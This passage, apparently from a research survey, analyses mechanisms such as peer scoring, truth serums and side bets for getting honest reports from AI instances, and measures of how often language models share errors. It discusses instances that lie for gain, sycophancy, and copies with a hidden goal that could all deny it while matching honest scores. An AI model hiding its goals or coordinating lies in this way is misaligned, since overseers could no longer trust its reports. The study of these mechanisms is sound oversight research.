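All these correlations are low, partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. Averaging over whole subject areas raised the correlation for peer scoring to 0.50. Going by the table, though, a developer with a strong and trustworthy judge should use it, and peer scoring is for developers without one.

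The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects.

Lying when instructed to may not resemble deception that arises by itself, so the researchers repeated the test with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Weak experts again did well. The results also depend on how many participants lie at once.

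### How the proposals differ

| | What an agent reports | Who supplies the beliefs | Do agents have to share a prior? | Does the theory include other reasons to lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Its experience | The designer | Yes | Not in the basic version |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a prediction | The agents | Yes | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Its whole type | The designer | No | Yes |
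| Qiu and colleagues | An answer | An expert model | Yes, in Theorem 1 | No |

Bergemann and colleagues compare their mechanism with Qiu and colleagues' method. They regard the basic point as much the same, but see two main differences. First, their designer knows the belief map, while Qiu and colleagues' method relies on the expert's predictions. Second, their mechanism gets agents to reveal capabilities and preferences as well as information about the world.

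No row of the table gives a company everything it would want for A, B and C. Only Bergemann and colleagues cover the case of an instance that gains by lying, and to do so they assume a knowledge of beliefs that the company doesn't have. An expert model could estimate those beliefs, but the company would then have to allow for the expert's errors. These errors matter more as the correlation gets weaker, as they did for an auctioneer.

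The proposals also use rewards in different ways. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts mechanism design with training. Mechanism design takes an agent's preferences as fixed and makes honesty the best choice in a particular situation, while training shapes the preferences and has to produce honesty that generalises. The theorem of Bergemann and colleagues belongs to mechanism design, so A has to care about the reward when it reports. In the training experiment, the model doesn't have to care about the score, because the score only selects which answers the training reinforces. But a developer who trains A this way needs it to stay honest on jobs that nobody scores, and the equilibrium theorems don't address that.

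### Doing without beliefs altogether

When there are many similar tasks, a designer doesn't need to estimate what agents believe. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), one model answers questions, and several models from different families judge whether each answer is correct. The method divides the questions into two batches. For each pair of judges and each batch, it counts how often both said "correct" (a), how often both said "incorrect" (d), and how often they disagreed in each direction (b and c). It then calculates ad − bc, the determinant of the table of counts, and rewards each judge with the product of the two batches' determinants.

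Suppose each batch has 20 questions, and two honest judges both say "correct" 9 times, both say "incorrect" 7 times, and disagree twice in each direction. Each batch gives 9 × 7 − 2 × 2 = 59, so the payment is 59² = 3,481. If both judges instead say "correct" every time, they agree on everything, but each batch gives 20 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0 and they earn nothing. The method thus avoids a problem that Chen and colleagues point out, which is that paying for agreement can reward two models for backing the same wrong answer.

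They prove that, under mild assumptions, honest judging maximises a judge's expected payment whatever the other judges do. But other strategies can tie with it. A judge that always said the opposite of what it thought would turn both determinants negative, leaving their product unchanged. The method also keeps each judge close to a truthful starting policy, which should rule this out.

On three sets of test questions, the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods, and models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion. Part of the gain may come from the method's majority vote among several judges. The judges also have no stake in the answers, so the result doesn't show that such payments could outweigh a reason to lie.

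### A truth serum for one model's answers

Mytsyk and colleagues use the Bayesian truth serum to train a model against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. The model generates a group of answers to the same true-or-false question while a simulated user pushes a view. Each answer comes with a prediction, from 0 to 100, of how many of the group will answer "true". The truth-serum score is the training reward, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers that scored above the group's average.

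Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. These results matched those from training on the correct answers with the same algorithm, and were comparable to those from two earlier methods that also need correct answers, though this method used considerably more computing power. The theory treats each sampled answer as an agent with private information, and Mytsyk and colleagues argue that the samples automatically share a prior because they come from the same model and prompt.

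They then removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered. The improvement disappeared without the score for accurate predictions. That score alone still made the model less sycophantic, but not by as much as the full reward did.

They also tested two variants of the truth serum designed to make honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, but neither reduced sycophancy. In one of them, honesty also scores at least as high as any other equilibrium. A simpler peer-scoring rule called the Peer Truth Serum lacks that guarantee and doesn't ask for predictions, but it did reduce sycophancy. The two rules that worked both give an answer a higher score as it becomes rarer, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this is what reduces sycophancy. Their evidence comes from only four rules and one set of questions. If they are right, the model improved for a reason other than the one in the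 theorems, and a developer couldn't count on a rule to work just because honesty is its highest-scoring equilibrium.

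## Whether copies of a model hold the right correlated information

Every result so far requires each agent to privately know something related to what the others know. Bidders in an auction usually meet this condition because they have had different experiences. Instances of one model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, and often the same prompt. Instance A can privately know what it has read that B and C haven't, and how its own reasoning happened to go. If its weights differ from theirs, it may also have different skills and goals.

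### What is private to an instance

Suppose the company gives two copies of a model the same module and the same prompt. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so the copies may reason differently and reach different conclusions. A copy's type is then just the conclusion it reached.

The two copies' conclusions are independent draws given the weights and the prompt, but they are correlated for anyone who doesn't know how the model tends to judge this particular module. Suppose the model concludes "heavy" nine times in ten for half of all modules, and one time in ten for the other half. A copy that concludes "heavy" is probably reading a module the model usually calls heavy, so it should expect another copy to agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A copy that concludes "light" should expect another copy to conclude "heavy" with probability 0.18. Because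 these beliefs differ, the separation condition holds, and modest bets can deter lies. But neither copy knows anything the company couldn't find out by running the prompt again, and their agreement shows only how the model usually judges such a module.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that written reasoning made two sizes of the model Qwen3 wrong less often but made their remaining errors more alike. Each model answered the same questions eight times, with written reasoning switched on and off. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 61–65% of the time without reasoning and 74–77% with it. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. On open-ended mathematics problems from MATH-500, the rate rose from 30–38% without reasoning to 49–51% with it.

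Something similar happens when models use tools. In 8,000 runs reported in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), all four models tested behaved differently from run to run on identical inputs. Consistent behaviour usually went with correct answers, but not on the hard tasks. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a hard task, and in 52 of those it was wrong.

In the repair example, the copies have the same weights but different evidence. A's type is what it found in the first module, and the separation condition holds because one team wrote all the modules. The company can't reproduce A's information without opening the module, so this case is the most like Crémer and McLean's auctions.

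The copies also interpret their evidence with the same weights, which can itself correlate their findings. Suppose the states of the modules are independent, but half of all programs use an old coding style that the model always mistakes for messy code, so it finds a heavy job in every module. It judges the other programs correctly. If A finds a heavy job, the program probably uses the old style, and B will also find one with probability 5/6. If A finds a light job, that probability is only ½. Provided A's beliefs reflect these frequencies, a bet on B's report can make A report its finding truthfully, even though the model wrongly classifies a quarter of all modules as heavy jobs.

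A company might also use variants of one base model, each fine-tuned (trained further) for a different job. A variant's type includes whatever the fine-tuning changed, such as a skill, a habit or a goal. Whether the separation condition holds for that part of the type depends on what the variant believes about the others' training. Suppose fine-tuning has given A a tool that reduces the effort heavy repairs take. If A thinks the others had the same training, having the tool changes its beliefs about them, and a bet can use that difference. If A thinks only its own training was different, Neeman's problem returns, because A has the same beliefs about the others as it would without the tool.

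Separately trained models differ in data, methods and developer, so each could have a great deal of information that the others lack. Their conclusions about the same question are still correlated, partly because the question has a right answer and partly because the models make similar mistakes, so the separation condition usually holds for conclusions. It may nearly fail for goals, because a model's own goal is little evidence about the goals of another developer's model. Using separately trained models may therefore give the company more independent opinions but make it harder to use bets to learn the models' goals.

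### Goals that all copies share

Copies can read different modules, but they share any goal that comes from the weights. Suppose the company suspects that a model has a hidden goal. A copy that has the goal is certain that the other copies have it too, and a copy without it is certain that they don't. These beliefs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are as far apart as possible, with a squared distance of 2. If a copy could gain at most 4 by lying about its goal, a quadratic score with a weight of 2 would be enough to deter the lie, compared with a weight of 18 for lies about the modules. A copy that has the goal and expects the others to admit it does best by admitting it too.

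But if every copy denies having the hidden goal, each gets the same perfect score as if every copy had admitted it. The company would see the same three matching denials whether the copies had no hidden goal or all had one and lied. So although truthful reporting is an equilibrium, the copies' agreement is not evidence that they are honest. This does not establish whether they would settle on lying.

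Another mechanism by Bergemann and colleagues shows what a designer loses when agents have identical goals. Two agents each choose a number, and the human wants both numbers to equal the true state of the world. Each agent prefers a number that differs from the truth by some amount, its bias, which only the agents know. The designer knows how the two biases are related, for example that they are equal and opposite. If one agent prefers to be 3 too high and the other 3 too low, the gap of 6 between their preferred numbers is enough to determine both biases. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards, based on the gap between the numbers the agents actually choose, that bring both numbers as close to the truth as the designer likes. If the agents had identical goals, their biases would be equal and the gap between their preferred numbers would be zero whatever the size of the bias, so the designer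 could not infer the bias from the gap.

The construction requires one agent's bias to fall as the other's rises. Two copies that both prefer to be 3 too high choose the same number, and so do two unbiased copies. The gap between their numbers is zero either way, so the designer can't use it to tell whether they are biased. In both mechanisms, the designer learns from differences between agents, which copies with the same goal don't have.

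### What agreement is worth

Shared mistakes have the same effect on reports about the world. Suppose two copies read the same module, which is equally likely to be light or heavy. Each copy is right with probability 0.8, and they always err together. If both report truthfully, their reports always agree, but both are wrong a fifth of the time.

Real models fall somewhere between this case and independent errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both are wrong with probability

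p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0 means one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and two models with equal error rates and a correlation of 1 err on exactly the same questions. When each model is wrong a fifth of the time, the formula gives a probability of 0.04 + 0.16ρ that both are wrong. The table applies it to the module, using two correlations that Liu (2026) measured on other questions in *LLMs as a Jury*: 0.47 for models from different families (groups of related models from one developer) and 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. The last column gives the penalty for a mismatch in the matching bet described earlier, where g is what an agent could gain by lying.

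| Correlation of errors | How often the two agree | Share of agreements that are wrong | Penalty for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% | 1.89g |
| 0.47 | 83% | 14% | 1.26g |
| 0.68 | 90% | 17% | 1.13g |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | g |

As the copies' errors become more alike, truthful reports become easier to get, but agreement becomes weaker evidence that the reports are correct. A company that chose copies only by how well its bets worked would prefer copies that always err together.

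Peer scoring also rewards copies for agreeing, even when they are wrong. In the method of Qiu and colleagues, an honest agent's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the other agent's, provided the expert has the correct joint frequencies of their answers. With two equally likely answers, copies that always agree score log 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum possible. If those copies are right 80% of the time, an instance that is always right would match either of them only 80% of the time and would score 0.19 against it.

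Qiu and colleagues expect better-informed agents to do well, because someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. An expert might learn this from a long answer that points out the trap, but not from the single word "light". Even with long answers, a copy that fell into the same trap may be the better guide to what another copy will write.

### How often models err alike

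Several recent studies have measured these correlations. Liu used four models from different developers, three sizes of Qwen, and repeated answers from one model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine families on a mixture of test questions. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activations.

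| | Same model, sampled again | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | – | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In each study, errors are less correlated between models from different families than within one family, but they are still far from independent. Using different families also reduces shared errors less than the drop in correlation suggests. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs from one family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, while pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from one family (8.4%). This is because correlation accounts for only part of the shared errors in the formula, and the models' own error rates account for the rest. A company that picks a less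 accurate model for variety may therefore end up with just as many shared mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models with the same developer or the same architecture agreed more often. A Llama model that handles images and the text model it appears to derive from gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them, so a shared origin can be hard to spot from the outside.

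Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for developer, architecture and size. The models they studied are now old, but the finding gives no reason to expect better models to make more independent mistakes.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

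9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more such models could never provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. On two other datasets, the nine models were worth 2.4 and 2.5 votes. The corresponding figures for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The right answer here was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so part of the gap may exist because the models read those sentences the same way, rather than because they made errors.

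How often models make the same mistakes also depends on the subject. All four models in Liu's panel gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and on none of the 60 problems from a mathematics competition, but on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

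Figures for pairs of models don't show how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In one case, either one or all three are wrong. In another, either none or two are wrong. Each case allows four combinations of right and wrong models, all equally likely. The errors of any two models are independent in both cases, but all three models are wrong a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed the same MATH-500 problem 5.2% of the time, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. The estimate rests on only 17 such problems. Still, a company that relies on three models to catch each other's mistakes should measure how often all three fail at once.

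Adding a different kind of evidence can help more than adding another model. *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, by elmerdata, describes a 2026 study by Yang Shu that added an outside check, such as running a test suite, to a panel of models. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points where the panel was split but didn't rise where it agreed, so the check didn't correct mistakes that the whole panel shared.

### Paying only for what is not common

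*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop peer scoring from rewarding information that everyone can easily get. It addresses paid data labelers who copy their answers from a language model. These workers often agree with each other, so ordinary peer scoring pays them well. In the proposed method, the buyer also asks a language model for labels and pays workers only for agreement that those labels don't explain.

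The method compares A's answer on one task with B's answer on the same task, and with B's answer on a different task that the buyer's model gave the same label. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and workers who tend to agree, A earns 1 for a match on the same task and loses 1 for a match across tasks. If A and B both just repeat the model's label, both comparisons produce a match, so A earns nothing.

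The method pays zero to two copies that always err together, because the company runs another copy on the module, gets the same answer, and learns nothing more from the reports. In the original repair example, where one team writes all the modules of each program, the company's copy has seen only what A and B have in common and can't tell light from heavy. A and B match with probability 2/3 on the same program and 1/2 across programs, so an honest report earns an average of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If A has a light module and reports "heavy", it earns an average of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Lying lowers A's average score by 1/3, so multiplying the score by 12 cancels the gain of 4 from lying. Twelve is also the difference between winning 4 and losing 8 in the original side bet.

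In general, write x and y for the two agents' reports and z for the buyer's label. The expected score for honest reports is half of

Σ P(z) Σ |P(x, y | z) − P(x | z)P(y | z)|,

where the outer sum runs over the labels and the inner one over pairs of reports. This is a form of conditional mutual information, which measures how much two reports reveal about each other once the label is known. It is zero if the reports are independent given the label.

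Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human labels for offensive comments and for preferences between chatbot answers, using five language models. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4, and measured how well each score separated cheats from real workers, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. On the preference data, their method reached 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the same method without the buyer's labels. The gain was much smaller on the offensive comments, from 0.92 to 0.94. The method worked best when the buyer's labels came from the model that the cheats were using. A company running its own copies has an advantage because it knows which model they are.

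When the researchers conditioned on one label from the same model, two of its other answers were still somewhat correlated. This can happen with the copies that call a module heavy either nine times in ten or one time in ten. They match 82% of the time on the same module and 50% of the time on different modules, an excess of 0.32. If the company conditions on one more run, the excess falls only to 0.12, because a single run doesn't settle which kind of module it is. Many runs would settle it, and the excess would approach zero. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if some correlation remains, workers can in some cases earn more by blending their own judgement with the model's than by reporting honestly.

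Conditioning also removes credit for correct shared knowledge, even though a company may still want that knowledge. It can't remove mistakes that copies make when they read private evidence. In the example with the old coding style, a copy that hasn't opened the program can't tell which style the program uses, so A's and B's false reports of heavy jobs still look like private information. If the company's copy reads the modules too, it will make the same mistake, but then the company no longer needs A and B to report what the modules contain.

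Before relying on bets, a company could test whether its instances hold private information that bets can use. It would collect their reports on many jobs where lying earns nothing, and run the model many times on everything the instances have in common. If the reports are independent given those runs, the instances have no such information, however often they agree. If some dependence remains, its size determines how large the bets must be, as the excess of 1/6 did above.

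The company would then inspect a sample of modules itself and check whether A's report predicts not only B's report but also the true state of B's module. It does when one team wrote all the modules. In the example with the old coding style, A's report predicts B's report but not the true state of B's module, which shows that the copies share only a mistake.

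## What the common prior contributes, and what fails without it

A company that tests its instances in this way learns how often their reports match. But an instance reacts to a bet according to its own beliefs about the others, which may differ from the frequencies the company counted. Crémer and McLean's auctions avoid this problem because the bidders share a prior and the seller knows it. The seller can then work out the belief map by conditioning, as the company did with the table for A and B. This makes it easy to confuse the assumption that the agents share a prior with the assumption that the designer knows what each type believes, though either can hold without the other.

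In an earlier example, A and B shared a prior that the company didn't know, and lying became profitable. Suppose instead that A and B have different priors and the company knows both. A thinks their findings match with probability 0.9, and B thinks 0.6. The company can offer each instance a different bet on a heavy report.

| | Probability of a match, in its own view | Prize for a match | Penalty for a mismatch | Honest heavy type expects | Lying light type expects |
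|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | −4 |
| B | 0.6 | 8 | 12 | 0 | −4 |

An honest instance expects to break even on each bet, and the bet cancels the gain of 4 from lying. Side bets therefore need the belief map but not the shared prior. Without a shared prior, though, the company may not break even on average. If the true probability is 2/3, the company collects an average of 1.17 when A honestly reports a heavy module and pays out an average of 1.33 when B does.

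A shared prior makes it easier for the company to learn what each type believes. If the instances' beliefs match the true frequencies, the company can work out those beliefs from a record of past jobs. Otherwise, it has to find out separately what A believes about B and what B believes about A.

### Should rational agents share a prior?

Economists also call the common prior assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi. Under this assumption, agents disagree only because they have learned different things, as Aumann explains in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Harsanyi argued, as Aumann reports in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

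Aumann's 1976 paper also shows how strong the common-prior assumption is. It proves that if two people share a prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

For example, take the three-instance prior used earlier, in which all the modules are light with probability 1/4, all are heavy with probability 1/4, and each mixed combination has probability 1/12. A finds a heavy module and gives probability 2/3 to C's module being heavy. B finds a light one and gives that same event probability 1/3. If they tell each other these numbers, A can infer that B's module is light, and B can infer that A's is heavy. Both then revise their probability to 1/2.

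The proof works by averaging. If A's probability for the event, a, is common knowledge, then A would assign a after any finding consistent with what A and B commonly know. Averaging over those findings with the prior therefore also gives a. The same steps for B give b. Because A and B share a prior, both averages equal the prior probability of the event given their common knowledge, so a = b.

Critics use Aumann's agreement theorem to argue against the common prior assumption. People often continue to disagree openly after hearing each other out, which rational people with a common prior could not do. A defender can reply that people are not fully rational or that they doubt each other's honesty, but then the assumption describes ideal agents rather than the ones a designer will meet.

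Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let preferences differ from person to person but not probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both from each person's own choices. It doesn't require two rational people to start from the same probabilities, just as it doesn't require them to like the same food.

Another defence of the common prior is that shared experience gradually removes disagreements. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, call this the most common justification for assuming that priors differ little, and examine it in a model of two people who learn. The defence is weaker if people can interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose A and B see the same long list of passed tests. A takes each pass as a sign of clean code, while B thinks the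 team wrote easy tests for its worst modules and so takes each pass as a sign of bad code. More passes will then increase their disagreement.

Aumann's 1987 paper showed that if all players share a prior and maximise their expected payoffs given their information, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of play that a mediator could produce by privately suggesting an action to each player, with nobody gaining by ignoring the suggestion. Aumann concluded that equilibrium follows unavoidably from the Bayesian view that agents should assign a probability to everything, including what the others will do.

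In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul objected that this depends on what the prior represents. If the model only describes what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, then there was no earlier stage at which they held a prior, and it is meaningless to say they shared one. The other reading is that the earlier stage was real. Gul calls this reading distinctively non-Bayesian, and finds it problematic that players would then have a common prior and hold beliefs about their own actions. Aumann had already answered the concern about players' own actions in his paper, where he said that the model takes the view of an outside observer who doesn't know what any player will choose.

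Aumann also replied to Gul in 1998. As Hanson (2006) summarizes it, Aumann's core argument is that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge that everyone is rational implies a common prior. Hanson adds that Morris and Gul did not find this compelling. The reply restates Harsanyi's premise, so it gives critics of that premise no new reason to accept it.

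Later work has mostly tried to do without the earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, look for versions of the assumption that still make sense when only present beliefs exist. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, argue that present beliefs come first, because different priors can lead to the same present beliefs. In the repair example, A might have started out thinking that 70% of modules are light while B thought 50%. If A still gives B's module a 2/3 chance of matching its own after either finding, A will react to every bet as before. Behaviour depends on whether the agents' present beliefs could have come from a common prior, whatever their real history.

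### A bet that everyone expects to win

Agents' present beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet that, whichever types they turn out to have, all of them expect to win. A bet here is a set of payments that sum to zero in every case. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, proves this in about a page and credits the result to Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg, who proved it independently.

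The simple half of the result is that agents who share a prior can't all expect to gain at every type from bets whose payments always sum to zero. If they did, averaging each agent's expected gains over its types, using the prior, would give a positive number for every agent. But because the payments sum to zero in every case, these averages must also sum to zero.

The other half uses the same geometry as Crémer and McLean's theorem. A prior for A is any weighted average of its types' beliefs, so A's possible priors form a solid shape with those beliefs at its corners. B's possible priors form another, and a common prior is a point that lies in both. If A and B both think that their findings match with probability 2/3, the shapes meet at a single point, which is the original table of probabilities. If A thinks the probability is 0.9 and B thinks it is 0.6, every prior of A's gives 0.9 to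 a match and every prior of B's gives 0.6. The shapes then don't meet, so a flat surface can separate them, and that surface defines a bet that both agents expect to win. In Crémer and McLean's proof, the surface separates one type of an agent from its other types and defines a bet that only liars expect to lose.

For example, B pays A 1 if their findings match, and A pays B 3 if they don't. A puts the probability of a match at 0.9, so it expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. B puts it at 0.6, so it expects to gain 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Both expect this gain whatever either has found.

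With more than two agents, Samet's proof works the same way, except that it produces one payment schedule for each agent, and the schedules sum to zero.

A common prior may still allow some bets. Suppose A and B agree about programs in one programming language and disagree about programs in another. A prior that gives the second language probability zero is common to both of them, so there is no bet that both expect to win in every case. But they could agree to bet only when the program is in the second language. To rule out these bets too, the common prior must give every type a positive probability. Morris's version of the theorem says that such a prior exists exactly when there is no bet that somebody sometimes expects to win and nobody ever expects to lose.

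*Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) extends Morris's version to infinitely many types, where the connection with an actual prior no longer holds. It constructs two cases that have exactly the same common priors, yet only one case allows such a bet. Common priors therefore don't determine whether such a bet exists, and Hellman and Pintér prefer the term "consistency of beliefs". This supports Gul's suspicion of the earlier stage, but it preserves what economists use the assumption for, because the absence of such bets is still a meaningful condition on present beliefs.

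### When the designer's list of beliefs is wrong

The two-agent example from Bergemann and colleagues shows what happens when the designer is mistaken about the belief map. The designer thinks that a type H agent assigns probability 2/3 to the other agent being type H, and that a type L agent is certain the other agent is type H.

Now let p be the probability that an agent of type H really gives to the other having type H. If the other agent is truthful, the scores worked out earlier mean that reporting H earns

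(7/9)p + (1/9)(1 − p) = 1/9 + (2/3)p,

and reporting L earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The lie pays more when 2p − 1 > 1/9 + (2/3)p, that is, when p > 5/6. The value of p depends on how likely the agent thought state 1 was before it learned its type. The designer assumes that probability was ½, but if it was r, then p = 2r/(1 + r), which exceeds 5/6 when r is above 5/7. An agent that starts out more than about 71% confident in state 1 will therefore lie if it expects the other to be honest.

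A common prior doesn't prevent this. Suppose both agents start with r = ¾, so that p = 6/7, while the designer still assumes ½. If each expects the other to be truthful, both report L whenever they have type H. The human then gets the wrong action whenever the state is 1, and does no better than by leaving the agents alone. The harm is smaller if the agents allow for each other's temptation to lie. In one equilibrium, type H reports truthfully 35 times in 36, and the human gets the right action about 97% of the time if the two states really are equally likely. But the mechanism doesn't help the agents settle on that equilibrium.

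The error in the designer's map from reports to beliefs is what gives agents a reason to lie. If the designer knew that r was ¾, it could replace 2/3 with 6/7 in the scoring formula, and honesty would again be best. The same fix works if one agent starts with ½ and the other with ¾, as long as the designer knows which agent has which prior.

The threshold of 5/6 is halfway between 2/3 and 1 because, under a quadratic score, an agent with no other reason to lie makes the report for which the designer's listed beliefs are closest to its own. In general, such an agent lies when the closest beliefs are those listed for another type.

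A designer who mainly fears overconfidence in type H can raise the threshold to about 0.91 by subtracting 0.1 from the score of every L report. This leaves an agent of type L less room for error, because it will lie if its own probability falls below 0.91 instead of 5/6.

When agents have another reason to lie, there is less room for error in the designer's probabilities. In the repair example, a light type gains 4 by reporting a heavy module, and the designer lists the probability that B reports "heavy" as 1/3 for a light type and 2/3 for a heavy type. The weight of the score determines how far a light type's real belief can rise before the agent lies.

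| Weight on the score | Light type is honest up to a probability of |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.333 |
| 36 | 0.417 |
| 72 | 0.458 |
| 720 | 0.496 |

A weight of 18 leaves no room for error. Larger weights move the limit towards ½, halfway between the two listed probabilities, but never past it. Beyond ½, larger weights increase the gain from lying. If a light type thinks B will report "heavy" with probability 0.55, lying gains it 5.2 at a weight of 18 and 8.8 at a weight of 72. Rewards that are unlimited and easy to give therefore protect a designer whose list is roughly right, but they make things worse if the list is badly wrong.

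### When agents openly disagree

Even a designer with a perfect belief map can get misleading results if the agents disagree. Zero-sum bets show this most clearly. Suppose again that two agents can each gain 4 by misreporting either signal. If both think their signals are more likely to match than not, no zero-sum bet can deter both. But suppose A thinks the signals match with probability 2/3, while B thinks they differ with probability 2/3. Perhaps A assumes that a careless team was careless everywhere, and B assumes the team had time to clean up only one of two modules.

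Suppose B pays A 6 if the reports match, and A pays B 6 if they differ. A expects to gain 2 from the bet by being honest and to lose 2 by lying, so the bet cancels the gain of 4 from a lie. The same is true of B. The bet costs the company nothing. The company could even charge each agent 2 to take part, and collect 4 on every job while both still expected to break even.

The agents together expect to gain 4 from payments that sum to zero, so at least one of them is wrong. If A is right about the signals, B loses an average of 2 per job before the charge and 4 after it. The scheme looks cheaper than any mechanism for getting the truth from agents with a common prior because the company's income comes from an agent that misjudges its chances.

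The participation constraint therefore guarantees less without a common prior. If the agents share a prior and no type expects to lose, the agents as a group don't lose on average. But if their priors differ, every type of every agent can expect to at least break even from a scheme that is certain to cost the group money.

Claims about total welfare also depend on a common prior. Under any single probability of a match, the agents' expected winnings from the bet sum to zero. The total of 4 comes from using A's probability for A's winnings and B's probability for B's. Kosenok and Severinov show how to divide the expected surplus among agents and types, and they use a common prior to calculate its size. Without one, a designer has to decide whose probabilities to use before judging one mechanism better than another.

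The theory sets no limit on the size of these bets. If the designer multiplies every payment by ten, each agent expects to gain 20 and will pay up to 20 to take part. If agents are risk-neutral and can bear any loss, the designer has no best mechanism, because a larger bet always brings in more. In practice, a limit on stakes also limits the problem. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a distance between the agents' beliefs and the nearest case with a common prior, and shows that this distance limits the gain all agents can openly expect, as a share of the largest stake. If A and B put the probability of a match at 0.9 and 0.6, the best bet gives each an expected gain of a fifth of the largest stake. If they put it at 0.67 and 0.66, the gain is below 1% of that stake. This result supports the rejection in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* of the view that "anything can happen"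 once priors differ. But side bets on weakly correlated information need very large stakes, so even a small share of the stake can exceed what an agent would gain by lying.

Agents left to themselves might not take all these bets. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, shows that when two people have different priors and each has private information, there is a range of odds at which neither will bet on either side, partly because someone who accepts a bet may know something the other doesn't. This caution protects agents less in a mechanism that every type joins, because joining then reveals nothing about an agent's private information.

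Disagreement can raise a seller's revenue in the same way. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies auctions in which some bidders may see others' bids before making their own. If the bidders share a prior about who can see whose bids, leaks can't raise the seller's revenue above the optimum that Myerson found for auctions without leaks. In one example, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The two bidders have independent values of at least 0.5, and Myerson's optimum is about 0.83.

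Suppose each bidder is certain that the other will see her bid and respond to it. She expects to win only if her bid is higher than the other's value, because otherwise the other will outbid her, so she bids higher. A bidder with a value of 2, for example, bids about 1.02 instead of 0.93. If in fact neither bidder can see the other's bid, the seller's average revenue is about 0.94, well above the usual limit.

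No common prior can produce these beliefs, since each bidder is certain that the other has the advantage. A common prior could make both bidders worry only if one of them actually saw the other's bid. That bidder could then bid low whenever the other did, and Häfner and colleagues show that the seller would lose at least as much from this as it gained from their worry.

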